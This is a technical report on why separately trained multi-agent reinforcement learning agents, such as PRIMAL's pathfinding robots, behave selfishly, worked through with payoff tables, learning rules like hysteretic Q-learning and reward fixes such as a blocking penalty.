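# Selfish behaviour in separately trained reinforcement learning agents: why it arises and what has been tried against it

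## Agents that learn side by side: the basic ideas

*PRIMAL* (Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues, 2018) describes simulated robots that learned in training to stay on their goals even when this blocked other robots, though nobody had programmed them to do so. Suppose one robot's goal is halfway along a corridor that is one robot wide, and a second robot behind it needs to reach the far end. Once the first robot reaches its goal, it has finished its task and loses nothing by staying there, so it doesn't move and the second cannot pass.

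The robots learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs learn at the same time in one environment, such as robots in a warehouse or cars on a road network. When each program's score counts only its own success, the group can settle into habits that serve the individual and hurt the rest. This can happen because the score rewards these habits, because learning settled on them even though other behaviour would have scored higher, or because a robot could not observe that anyone was waiting. A penalty for blocking may fix a badly written score, but it does little for a robot that cannot observe what it is blocking.

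### One agent: return, policy and policy gradient

An *agent* is a program that observes its environment, chooses actions and receives rewards. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes this cycle as a series of time steps. At step $t$, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, then the environment changes and returns a single number, the reward $r^t$. A designer writes the rule that produces the reward. The agent does not know this rule beforehand, and the reward does not show which action would have been right, so the agent has to try actions and see what follows.

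The quantity to maximise is the expected *return*, which adds up all rewards from now on and gives later ones less weight:

$$u^t = r^t + \gamma\, r^{t+1} + \gamma^2 r^{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 36% of its value, and one a hundred steps away for less than 1%. Albrecht and colleagues treat $\gamma$ as part of the goal, not as a setting to tune. In the corridor, a robot that makes way gives something up at once, while anything it gains comes later and is discounted.

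The *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid o)$, is the rule that turns an observation $o$ into a choice of action $a$, usually by giving each action a probability. In this report the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights. If the agent observes only part of its world, a policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one with memory (Amato, 2024, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). Many networks therefore carry some memory of earlier steps.

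A *value estimate* $V(o)$ predicts the return that the agent will collect from now on if it keeps following its current policy. An action value $Q(o,a)$ predicts the return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows that policy. Q-learning, a simple and widely used method, learns action values from experience and mostly takes the action with the highest value.

*Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. A basic version, which Amato gives in nearly this form, changes the weights $\psi$ after each action by

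$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha\,\gamma^t\,(G - b)\,\nabla \log \pi_\psi(a \mid o)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size, $G$ is the return that followed the action, and $b$ is a baseline, usually the value estimate. The last factor is the direction of weight change that makes the chosen action more likely. The weights move in that direction if the return exceeds the baseline and in the opposite direction if it falls short. Single returns are noisy, so *actor-critic* methods replace $G$ with the reward just received plus the discounted value estimate for the next step. The policy is the "actor" and the value estimate is the "critic".

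Each update changes the policy only slightly, so training can end in a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would do better.

### Several agents at once

With several agents, each agent $i$ has its own observation $o_i$, action $a_i$ and reward $r_i$, while the next state of the environment depends on all the agents' actions. Training a single policy to choose every agent's action soon becomes impractical because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, give an example with seven agents that have six actions each. A learner that estimates a value for every joint action must store $6^7$, or 279,936, values per state, while seven agents that each estimate values only for their own actions store 42 in total. A central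 policy also needs a working communication link to every agent at every step.

*Independent learning* avoids both problems. Each agent improves its own policy from its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. The agents can use any single-agent method, each running its own copy.

The price is that the environment no longer holds still. Let $T$ give the true probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ for each combination of actions. What agent $i$ experiences is an average of $T$ over whatever the others happen to do. Following Albrecht and colleagues, with $a_{-i}$ for the actions of all agents except $i$:

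$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

The environment's dynamics $T$ stay fixed, but the other agents' policies $\pi_j$ change as they learn, so $T_i$ changes too. Researchers call such an environment *non-stationary*.

Suppose the corridor also has a side bay next to the first robot's goal. Early in training, the first robot picks among its five actions (four moves and waiting) more or less at random, so on any given step it moves into the bay with a probability of about 0.2. It therefore makes sense for the second robot to wait a few steps. Once the first robot has learned to stay on its goal, that probability drops to nearly zero and waiting achieves nothing. The second robot's value estimates are now wrong, even though the corridor's layout hasn't changed. As the second robot adapts, it changes the first robot's environment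 in turn.

The standard convergence proofs for single-agent methods assume a stationary environment, so independent learners lose that guarantee, as Matignon and colleagues note. They also identify exploration as a source of noise. A learning agent must occasionally try a random action, and if each of $n$ agents does so with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that at least one is exploring on a given step is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With ten agents and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that chance is about 40%. When an agent's usual action suddenly yields a low reward, the agent cannot tell whether a neighbour has changed its policy, was only exploring, or had nothing to do with it.

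An *individual reward* gives each agent a number for its own result, while a *team reward* gives all agents the same number. *POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024), a software platform for testing robot navigation, offers both. Under its individual reward, an agent receives 1 when it reaches its own goal and 0 otherwise. Under its team reward, every agent receives the number of goals reached on that step divided by the number of agents. If one agent in a team of eight reaches its goal on a given step, the individual reward gives that agent 1 and the others 0, and the team reward gives all eight 0.125.

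The team reward removes the conflict of interest, since whatever is best for one agent is now best for all. But it also makes it harder to learn which actions helped. Seven robots have just received 0.125 whether or not they helped, and the learning method has to work out who contributed, a difficulty known as *credit assignment*. A common reward also doesn't guarantee that the group finds the best joint arrangement, because independent learners can still fail to coordinate. In practice, designers also mix individual and team rewards. Sartoretti and colleagues penalise each robot for its own time away from its goal and add a bonus when the whole team has arrived.

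*Centralised training with decentralised execution* falls between fully central and fully independent learning, and is the most common arrangement according to Amato. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the training program can use every agent's observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. A typical design gives the extra information to the critic. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says this is legitimate because critics are not used during execution. A critic that receives the other agents' actions does not have to treat their effects as unexplained noise.

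However, a better-informed critic does not change what the agent learns to maximise. If the reward is individual, the critic predicts the agent's own return more accurately, but that return still does not account for the robot stuck in the corridor.

### One set of weights, separate rewards

Under *weight sharing*, also called parameter sharing, all agents use the same policy network. They still act differently, because each feeds in its own observation. Training is faster because every agent's experience improves the one network, and the finished policy can run on any number of robots. Sharing a network does not give agents a shared interest, though people often assume it does. Sartoretti and colleagues trained their robots this way, and the robots still learned to block each other.

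The update rule shows why sharing weights does not help by itself. With a shared network the policy gradient adds up one term per agent:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha \sum_i \gamma^t\,(G_i - b_i)\,\nabla \log \pi_\psi(a_i \mid o_i)$$

Suppose robot 1 stays on its goal and robot 2 is stuck behind it, with the same network controlling both. Robot 2's low return $G_2$ multiplies the gradient for robot 2's own actions, so the network learns something about being stuck. The gradient for robot 1's decision to stay is multiplied by $G_1$, which is high if the rewards are purely individual. No term links robot 1's staying to robot 2's delay, even though the same network will control a blocked robot in other episodes.

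Papers do not use the labels "centralised" and "decentralised" consistently. Amato classifies weight sharing as centralised training, whereas Skrynnik and colleagues list an independent Q-learning method as both weight-sharing and decentralised in its learning. It is therefore safer to check which weights the agents share, what the training program has access to, and whose results count towards each agent's reward.

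The word "selfish" can describe an agent's reward or its behaviour, and neither use implies a motive. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, call drivers selfish when their reward is minus their own travel time. Sartoretti and colleagues also use the word for behaviour, such as stopping on a goal and shutting others out. A network gives "stay" a high probability because staying led to higher reward in training, not because it has any attitude towards the robot behind it.

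Agents can also behave selfishly under a team reward or helpfully under an individual one. A robot with a team reward may block a corridor because it cannot see the robot that is waiting, and a robot with a purely individual reward may clear the way if its next task is elsewhere. The word "cooperative" can likewise describe either rewards or behaviour. Amato uses it to mean that all agents receive one common reward, as do Matignon and colleagues, while Sartoretti and colleagues say that agents cooperate when they act for the benefit of the group and not only for themselves.

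### Multi-agent pathfinding and its measures

The corridor is an example of *multi-agent pathfinding*, the well-studied problem of moving many agents from their starts to their goals on a shared map without collisions. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual terms. The map is a graph, meaning a set of places with links between them. On each time step, an agent either waits or moves to a neighbouring place. Two agents may never occupy the same place at the same time, and most planners also forbid them to swap places in a single step, since they would have to pass through each other.

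In most experiments the graph is a *grid world*, a board of free and blocked cells with moves in four directions. This leaves out much of real robotics. *The Cost of Classical Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Combrink, Roselli and Fabian, 2026) says that this formulation is still dominant, and that it assumes all moves take equally long and conflicts depend on which cells the robots occupy, not on their shapes. On a square grid, a plan is guaranteed to be collision-free only for round robots with a radius of at most about 0.35 of a cell's width.

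The rules must also specify what happens to an agent once it reaches its goal. Under the "stay at target" rule, which Stern and colleagues found in most earlier work, the agent waits there until all the others are done, and so becomes an obstacle. Under "disappear at target", it is removed and no longer blocks the corridor. In the *lifelong* version, each agent receives a new goal on reaching the old one, as a warehouse robot would. The parked robot is therefore partly a result of the task's rules. Lifelong tasks remove one reason for parking, but the corridor is still just as narrow.

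A classical *central planner* is a search program that has the whole map and plans all moves together. Learned policies usually have much less information. In Sartoretti and colleagues' set-up, a robot has a *limited field of view* of 10 by 10 cells around itself, which shows obstacles, nearby robots and those robots' goals. It also receives the direction and distance to its own goal. The small window keeps the network's input the same size on any map, but it also means a robot may enter a long corridor without detecting that the far end is closed.

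Two robots acting on separate observations may choose the same cell. Skrynnik and colleagues' simulator prevents collisions with a *collision shield*, which replaces colliding moves with safe ones just before the robots carry them out. In its basic setting, robots that choose the same cell all stay where they are. Even with a shield, two robots that keep choosing the same cell can block each other until time runs out.

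An *episode* is one run of the task, and it ends when every robot is on its goal or when a fixed limit of steps is up. Researchers judge the result by a handful of measures:

- *Success rate* is usually the share of episodes in which all agents reach their goals. *Where Paths Collide* (2025), a survey of the field, instead defines it as the share of agents that do. If one robot in 64 is shut out, the run scores 98% by the survey's definition and counts as a failure by the stricter one.
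- *Makespan* is the number of steps until the last agent arrives, which is also the length of a successful episode. *Sum of costs* adds up the arrival times of all agents. If three robots arrive after 6, 9 and 20 steps, the makespan is 20 and the sum of costs is 35.
- *Throughput* applies to the lifelong task, where nobody is ever finished. It is the number of goals reached by all agents together, divided by the number of steps.

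A method that solves only easy maps can have a short average makespan over the maps it solved, so that average means little without the success rate. Throughput does not show which robots made the deliveries, so it can stay reasonably high when a few robots have a clear path and others are stuck in a queue.

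## Two learners and a table of payoffs

A low success rate or throughput shows that a group is doing badly, but not why. With two agents and two or three actions each, every outcome fits in a small table, and the learning updates need only a few lines of algebra. In the tables below, both agents choose once, at the same time, and receive their rewards. There are no corridors or limited fields of view, so any failure comes from the rewards or the learning process.

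### The term an independent learner leaves out

Let $J_i$ be agent $i$'s expected return and $\psi_i$ the weights of its policy. Each $J_i$ depends on the policies of all the agents. An independent learner that uses a policy gradient changes its own weights in the direction that raises its own return:

$$\psi_i \leftarrow \psi_i + \alpha\, \nabla_{\psi_i} J_i$$

A designer who wants the whole group to do well would want each agent to raise the sum of the returns. The direction for that is

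$$\nabla_{\psi_i} \sum_j J_j \;=\; \nabla_{\psi_i} J_i \;+\; \sum_{j \neq i} \nabla_{\psi_i} J_j$$

The independent learner follows $\nabla_{\psi_i} J_i$ and omits the rest, which is the effect of its policy on everyone else's return. For the robot parked in the corridor, the omitted part includes the entire delay it causes the robot behind it. The parked robot could not estimate that part even in principle, because its training data doesn't include the other robot's rewards.

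The omission is often harmless, as when two robots work at opposite ends of a warehouse and the omitted part is close to zero. It matters when the omitted part is larger than the agent's own gradient and points in the opposite direction.

A team reward includes the effect of an agent's actions on the other agent, which an individual reward leaves out. In the two-frog game of *Quantum Frog* (2026), for example, frog A's return under the team reward falls if A's action leads to frog B being hit.

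### A coordination failure

In the first table, each agent can cooperate or act selfishly. Each cell gives the row agent's payoff and then its partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner acts selfishly |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent acts selfishly** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, while a hunter who goes after a hare gets one whatever the other does.

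Let $p$ be the probability that the first agent cooperates and $q$ the probability that its partner does. The first agent's expected return and its gradient are

$$J_1 = 4pq + 3(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial J_1}{\partial p} = 4q - 3$$

An agent therefore does better by cooperating only if its partner cooperates more than three quarters of the time. An untrained policy usually gives both actions similar probabilities, so suppose both agents start with a 1/2 probability of cooperating. Each agent's gradient is then $-1$, so both become less cooperative, which makes cooperating even less worthwhile for each of them. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of cooperating goes from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.26 and 0.06, and reaches zero on the fourth update. Each agent now earns 3, up from 2.5 at the start, so a plot of the rewards would look like successful training.

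The omitted term is $\partial J_2/\partial p = 4q$. Adding it gives $8q - 3$, which is $+1$ at the same starting point. Agents that followed the full gradient would become more cooperative at every step and reach the outcome worth 4 to each of them after three updates.

Both outcomes are *equilibria* (often called Nash equilibria), meaning that no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Switching alone would lower an agent's payoff by 1 if both are cooperating and by 3 if both are acting selfishly. The agents are stuck in one equilibrium although another would be better for both, which is called a *coordination failure*.

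If both agents take small gradient steps on their probabilities, they reach cooperation only when $p + q$ exceeds 1.5 at the start, which is true of one in eight starting points picked uniformly at random. Including the omitted term lowers this threshold to 0.75, so about 72% of starting points lead to cooperation. The other 28% still lead to the selfish outcome, which is a local optimum even for the sum of the returns.

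A small change to the payoffs can also change which outcome the learners reach. The stag hunt in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2026) also gives each agent 4 for joint cooperation and 3 for joint selfishness, but both get 0 if their choices differ. A selfish agent now gets 3 only if its partner is selfish too, so the threshold drops from 3/4 to 3/7. Two learners that start at 1/2 would therefore drift towards cooperation.

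### A social dilemma

The second table is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner acts selfishly |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent acts selfishly** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, acting selfishly pays 5 instead of 3. If the partner is selfish, it pays 1 instead of 0. The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial p} = 3q - \bigl(5q + (1-q)\bigr) = -1 - q$$

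This is negative for every value of $q$, so no starting point leads to cooperation. The only equilibrium is for both agents to act selfishly and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. This is a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each agent gets more by acting selfishly, but all get less when all do so than if all had cooperated.

Here the omitted term is $4 - q$, and the full gradient is $3 - 2q$, which is always positive. Agents rewarded with the sum of both payoffs would learn to cooperate from any starting point.

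Rudd-Jones and colleagues trained pairs of independent learners, including pairs of neural networks using deep Q-learning, on a prisoner's dilemma with these four payoffs. When the networks explored by choosing actions with higher estimated values more often, their policies mostly ended up near mutual selfishness, as expected from the gradient.

The trained agents act selfishly in both games, so we can't tell from their behaviour alone which game they are in. We can tell the games apart by fixing one agent's policy at "cooperate" and retraining the other. In the stag hunt, the retrained agent learns to cooperate, because the reward is 4 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, but in the prisoner's dilemma it learns to exploit its partner. A better starting point or better exploration can therefore solve the coordination failure in the stag hunt, while in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma the rewards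 have to change. Repeated play offers other possibilities, discussed later with language models trained in social dilemmas.

### When a shared reward still leads to the wrong choice

With a team reward the agents have no conflict of interest, and no part of the gradient is missing. They can still fail. The standard example is the climbing game, which comes from Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Each agent has three actions, and both receive the number in the cell:

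| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best pair is (a, a), worth 11. Early in training, however, each agent explores, so its partner faces something close to a random choice among a, b and c. An independent learner only finds out how much each of its own actions pays on average:

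| Action | Average for agent 1 | Average for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 |
| b | (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67 | (−30 + 7 + 0)/3 = −7.67 |
| c | (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67 | (0 + 6 + 5)/3 = 3.67 |

Action c is the best choice for both agents, so they start out with the safe pair worth 5. The averages behind this choice are correct, since action a is a bad choice against a random partner. If the partner splits its other choices evenly between b and c, a becomes the best choice only once the partner picks it more than about 61% of the time, so neither agent has a reason to be the first to switch to a.

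Claus and Boutilier followed a pair of Q-learners through about 2,500 rounds. The two soon settled on (c, c). One agent then found through occasional exploration that b gave a payoff of 6 while its partner kept playing c. Once it had switched to b, the other agent did better with b as well, and they arrived at (b, b), worth 7. They stayed there because an agent that switched on its own would lose at least 1, and reaching (a, a) would require both to switch at once.

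Claus and Boutilier also tested *joint-action learners*, which observe the partner's action and store a value for every pair of actions, but the extra information did not help much. Such a learner stores the value 11 for (a, a), but when it chooses, it weights the stored values by how often its partner has taken each action, and so arrives at roughly the averages above. Claus and Boutilier also proposed more optimistic ways to explore, which made good outcomes more likely in a related game.

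### Five causes, and learning rules that ignore bad news

Matignon and colleagues sort the failures of independent learners with a common reward into five causes. Two of them are the moving environment and the noise from other agents' exploration, both described earlier. The remaining three show up clearly in small tables:

- *Shadowed equilibria.* A good equilibrium is hard to find if leaving it alone can cost an agent more than leaving some safer pair. In the climbing game, one agent's departure from (a, a) can bring −30, while a departure from (c, c) brings 0 at worst. Other researchers use the term *relative overgeneralisation* for the resulting drift to safe actions.
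- *Pareto selection.* There may be several equally good equilibria that do not mix. If (a, a) and (c, c) both pay 10 but (a, c) pays 0, each agent can pick an action that belongs to a best pair and still get nothing.
- *Stochastic rewards.* In one variant of the climbing game, (b, b) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability. An agent that receives 0 cannot tell whether it was unlucky or its partner did something else.

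Several learning rules deal with shadowed equilibria by giving less weight to bad results, on the theory that the partner was probably just exploring. *Hysteretic Q-learning*, which Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat had introduced earlier, uses two step sizes. After action $a$ in state $s$ brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the agent computes $\delta = r + \gamma \max_u Q(s',u)$ and updates

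$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge Q(s,a)\\ (1-\beta)\,Q(s,a) + \beta\,\delta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \text{with } \alpha > \beta$$

Good results thus raise an estimate quickly and bad ones lower it slowly. Take $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$ in the climbing game, again with a random partner. Agent 1's estimate for action a settles around the value $Q$ at which upward and downward steps balance:

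$$0.1\,(11 - Q) = 0.01\,(Q + 30) + 0.01\,Q \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q \approx 6.7$$

The same calculation gives about 4.8 for b and 4.2 for c. For agent 2, the values of a, b and c are about 6.7, 3.3 and 5.4. Both agents now prefer a, so they reach the pair worth 11.

*Distributed Q-learning* ignores bad results entirely, so each estimate is the best result so far. *Recursive FMQ* sets each estimate between the average and the best result, depending on how often the best result occurs. A fourth rule, *WoLF PHC*, has an agent change its policy slowly when it is doing better than its past average and quickly when doing worse. Matignon and colleagues compared these with ordinary Q-learning over 500 trials per game, with the exploration settings tuned for each rule. The table gives the share of trials that ended on a best pair. The penalty game has two best pairs worth 10, a safe pair worth 2, and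 a penalty of 100 if each agent chooses its action from a different best pair.

| Learning rule | Penalty game | Climbing game | Climbing, one random payoff | Climbing, all payoffs random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 97% | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| WoLF PHC | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
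| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Optimistic agents solve the original climbing game but fail as the payoffs become random, because they cannot tell a lucky draw from a good partner. Ordinary Q-learning's 97% in the penalty game depended on how quickly the agents reduced their exploration, and with other schedules the figure was as low as 0%.

Results from small tables carry over only partly to larger tasks. Matignon and colleagues also had two predators chase a prey on a 10 by 10 grid, where both lost 50 points if they collided or if one attacked without support. WoLF PHC and hysteretic Q-learning did best, with around 40 captures per trial each, although WoLF PHC had never found the best pair in the climbing game. Distributed Q-learning made about 25 captures per trial and incurred 6,109 penalties over the last 1,000 trials, compared with 3,333 for hysteretic Q-learning. Ordinary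 Q-learning made the fewest captures but incurred the fewest penalties, 2,325.

These optimistic rules assume that the agents share a reward. With individual rewards, their effect depends on the game. Suppose the partner cooperates half the time and the step sizes are as before. In the stag hunt, a hysteretic learner's estimate for cooperating settles around 3.6, above the 3 for acting selfishly, so optimism overcomes the coordination failure. In the prisoner's dilemma, the estimates are about 2.7 for cooperating and 4.6 for acting selfishly. An agent gets its highest payoff there by exploiting a cooperative partner, and an optimistic learner gives that result the most weight.

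### What convergence proofs guarantee

As explained in the first section, independent learners lose the usual convergence guarantees, but researchers have restored them for some classes of games. Claus and Boutilier proved that, in repeated games with a common reward, Q-learners that gradually stop exploring will almost surely settle on an equilibrium, given suitable step sizes. That equilibrium need not be a good one, as the climbing game shows.

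Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, proved a similar result for games with many states and individual rewards. A *Markov potential game* is one that has a single function $\Phi$ of all the policies, the potential, such that whenever one agent changes its policy from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$, its own expected return changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$:

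$$V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

Here $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return from a given starting state, and $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the other agents' policies. Games with a common reward qualify, with the common return as $\Phi$. Many games in which agents compete for shared resources also qualify, such as one where drivers choose between two roads.

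The proof uses the fact that each agent's gradient of its own return equals the gradient of $\Phi$ with respect to that agent's policy. Agents that each follow their own gradient are therefore jointly following the gradient of $\Phi$. Leonardos and colleagues show that any point where $\Phi$ levels off is close to an equilibrium. Getting within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium, meaning that no agent could gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing its policy alone, takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ updates with exact gradients and $1/\epsilon^6$ with gradients estimated from samples.

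The climb may end on a lower peak, as Leonardos and colleagues point out. A further problem is that the highest peak of $\Phi$ need not be the best outcome for the agents. The stag hunt above is a potential game with

$$\Phi = 4pq - 3p - 3q$$

The potential is 0 if both agents are selfish and −2 if both cooperate, so even a method that always maximised the potential would reach the selfish outcome, worth 3, instead of the cooperative one, worth 4. The prisoner's dilemma is also a potential game, with $\Phi = -p - q - pq$, which is highest when neither agent cooperates. In that game, the theorem guarantees that independent learners will end up close to the selfish outcome.

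The *price of anarchy* measures how much worse an equilibrium can be than the best outcome, by comparing the total cost in the worst equilibrium with the lowest possible total cost. Leonardos and colleagues left the price of anarchy in Markov potential games as an open problem.

The theorem also assumes that every agent observes the full state and that its policy stores a separate probability for each action in each state. Neither assumption holds for a robot with a small field of view and a neural network. The theorem's guarantee also covers only very small step sizes. In an experiment by Leonardos and colleagues, eight agents chose among four locations and had to avoid overcrowding them. The guarantee required a step size of about 0.00000001, but the agents reached the expected equilibrium in all ten runs with a step size of 0.0001. At 0.001, they no longer converged reliably.

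### Independent learners that did well

Independent learning does badly in the climbing game, but Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that it does not always do badly on tasks that need close coordination. In the challenge's tasks, each agent controls one unit in the strategy game StarCraft II, and the team has to defeat an army run by the game's built-in AI. The agents observe only what is near them and receive a team reward.

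Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used *independent PPO*. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a policy gradient method that limits how far one round of updates can change the policy. It does this by removing any incentive to move the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one above 1.2 or below 0.8. In independent PPO, each agent's critic uses only that agent's own observations. They compared it with MAPPO, a version of PPO with a central critic that receives the full state of the game. On three difficult maps, independent PPO won 80%, 60% and 90% of its test games, compared with the 0%, 9% and 80% that MAPPO's developers had reported at the time.

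Without the limit on updates and a similar limit on the critic, the independent learners did poorly on all six maps in that test, and a lower learning rate did not make up for the loss. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that the limit suppresses disastrous updates while the other agents' policies are changing. They also suggest that because a battle lasts many steps, agents can often replace one difficult simultaneous choice with a series of easier ones. The climbing game has only one step. Independent PPO still failed on a stag hunt with a penalty for hunting alone, so the weakness remains in some tasks.

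This is good evidence that independent learners can coordinate, but it has little bearing on selfishness because the team reward had already removed the conflict of interest. The agents also shared network weights, so they were not fully independent.

Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, compared the two PPO variants on other cooperative tasks. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, independent PPO made 2.7 deliveries per episode and MAPPO made 0.12. In a foraging task where three agents sometimes had to lift food together, MAPPO did better when the agents had a limited view, and the two were about equal when the agents could see everything. A central critic seems to help in some tasks and hurt in others, so StarCraft results alone do not settle which method is better.

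Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, removed neural networks from the comparison by having every learner store its values in a table. Two predators chased two prey on a small grid. Predators that learned values for joint actions from a summed reward coordinated no more than predators that learned separately from their own rewards. However, a single predator could catch prey alone, so teamwork was optional. Joint values helped in one setting on the smaller grid, where the prey were faster and no agent tired. There, the predators caught the prey in 42% less time when both acted on the best joint action. Doing so did not help in any setting on the larger grid, because the predators in most cases had never tried the best joint action.

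In the warehouse, MAPPO's robots rarely got in each other's way, but that was because they hardly delivered anything. High returns can also hide poor coordination. Cardei and colleagues also built a task in which agents divide up jobs, and an agent loses a turn if a closer teammate has picked the same job. In 38 of the 121 pairs of learning methods whose returns differed by at most 1%, agents lost at least twice as many turns under one method as under the other. The researchers then retrained three of the methods with a penalty for each agent that lost a turn. The rate of conflicts fell by 22%, 12% and 4%, while the return from the task itself changed by less than 0.4% in every case.

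## Robots that stop on their goals and block others

PRIMAL's robots face a longer version of the choice in the stag hunt. A robot that makes way for another loses a little reward and gains from it only if the whole team then finishes. The remedy aimed most directly at robots that stay on their goals was a penalty for blocking others, and several later systems kept a modified version of it.

### The task and its rewards

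Eight robots trained together on each map, a square grid with random obstacles. At each time step, they acted one at a time in random order. Each episode lasted at most 256 steps. The robots shared a network with a memory component, trained for about 20 days with an actor-critic method.

During training, the program limited each robot to possible moves, so it could not choose to move into a wall. The program also stopped robots from moving back to the cell they had just left, because their policies otherwise tended to move them back and forth between two cells.

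The basic rewards were as follows:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Moving one cell | −0.3 |
| Waiting away from the goal | −0.5 |
| Resting on the goal | 0 |
| Colliding with another robot | −2 |
| All robots on their goals at once | +20 |

Robots are penalised more for waiting than for moving to encourage them to explore, and training went poorly when the two penalties were equal. Apart from the collision penalty, the final bonus is the only part of the reward that depends on what happens to the other robots.

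### Why a robot stays

With purely selfish learning, the system failed on dense maps with many narrow passages. The robots hurried to their goals and never left them, but Sartoretti and colleagues point out that letting others pass would have ended the episode sooner and given every robot a higher reward.

A small calculation helps to explain this. It is an illustration, not one of the published experiments. Suppose a robot is resting on its goal in a corridor while another waits to get past. To make way, the first robot has to move three cells to a side bay, wait there for two steps and move three cells back. With PRIMAL's discount factor of 0.95, this costs

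$$0.3\,(1+0.95+0.95^2) + 0.5\,(0.95^3+0.95^4) + 0.3\,(0.95^5+0.95^6+0.95^7) \approx 2.35$$

If every other robot is on its goal by the time the first one returns, the bonus arrives on the eighth step and is worth $20 \times 0.95^7 \approx 13.97$. If the robot stays, it receives 0 on every step and the bonus never comes. With $p$ as the probability that everyone else finishes in time, making way pays only if

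$$13.97\,p > 2.35, \quad \text{or } p > 0.17$$

The chance that all seven other robots are on their goals at the same moment reaches 17% only if each is there with a probability of at least 78%, assuming the robots are independent and equally likely to be on their goals. Untrained robots, which move more or less at random, rarely come close.

The bonus also loses value quickly with time. Even a guaranteed bonus is worth less than 2.35 if it arrives after the 42nd step. The largest training maps were 70 cells wide, so a robot far from its goal could easily need longer. Without discounting, a robot that made way would lose 2.8 and gain 20. But the robots were learning to maximise the discounted return, and staying sometimes gave them a higher one.

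Early failures probably strengthened the habit. Each time a robot left its goal and no bonus followed, the update made leaving less likely. Later in training, the other robots became more reliable and leaving would have started to increase a robot's reward, but by then the robots hardly ever tried it.

This is mostly a coordination failure, as in the stag hunt, because a robot benefits from making way once it can rely on the rest of the team. Sartoretti and colleagues likewise describe resting on the goal as a local maximum. The reward is also part of the cause when the last robot is far away, because it is discounted. Missing information contributes too, since a robot cannot respond to a queue outside its field of view.

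### The blocking penalty

To decide which robots are blocking, the training program uses A\*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path on a map. For each robot in turn, it takes these steps:

1. Find the shortest path from the robot's position to its goal, with the other robots in place as obstacles.
2. Remove one of the other robots from the map and find the shortest path again.
3. If the path is now more than 10 steps shorter, or if there was no path before, count the removed robot as blocking.
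4. Put that robot back and repeat the test with the next one.

A robot that stays on its goal and blocks another receives a reward of −2 for that step. For example, the penalty applies if the resting robot lengthens another robot's path from 12 steps to 25, but not if it lengthens the path from 12 steps to 20.

The penalty covers long detours as well as complete blockages because each robot has a small field of view and no good reason to head for a way round that it cannot see. Sartoretti and colleagues therefore chose a threshold of 10 steps, to match the width of the field of view.

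In the corridor example, blocking for eight steps reduces the robot's return by $2\,(1 + 0.95 + \cdots + 0.95^7) \approx 13.5$, while making way reduces it by 2.35. Even two steps of blocking reduce it by 3.9. The robot now does better by making way whether or not the team finishes, so its choice no longer depends on the seven other robots.

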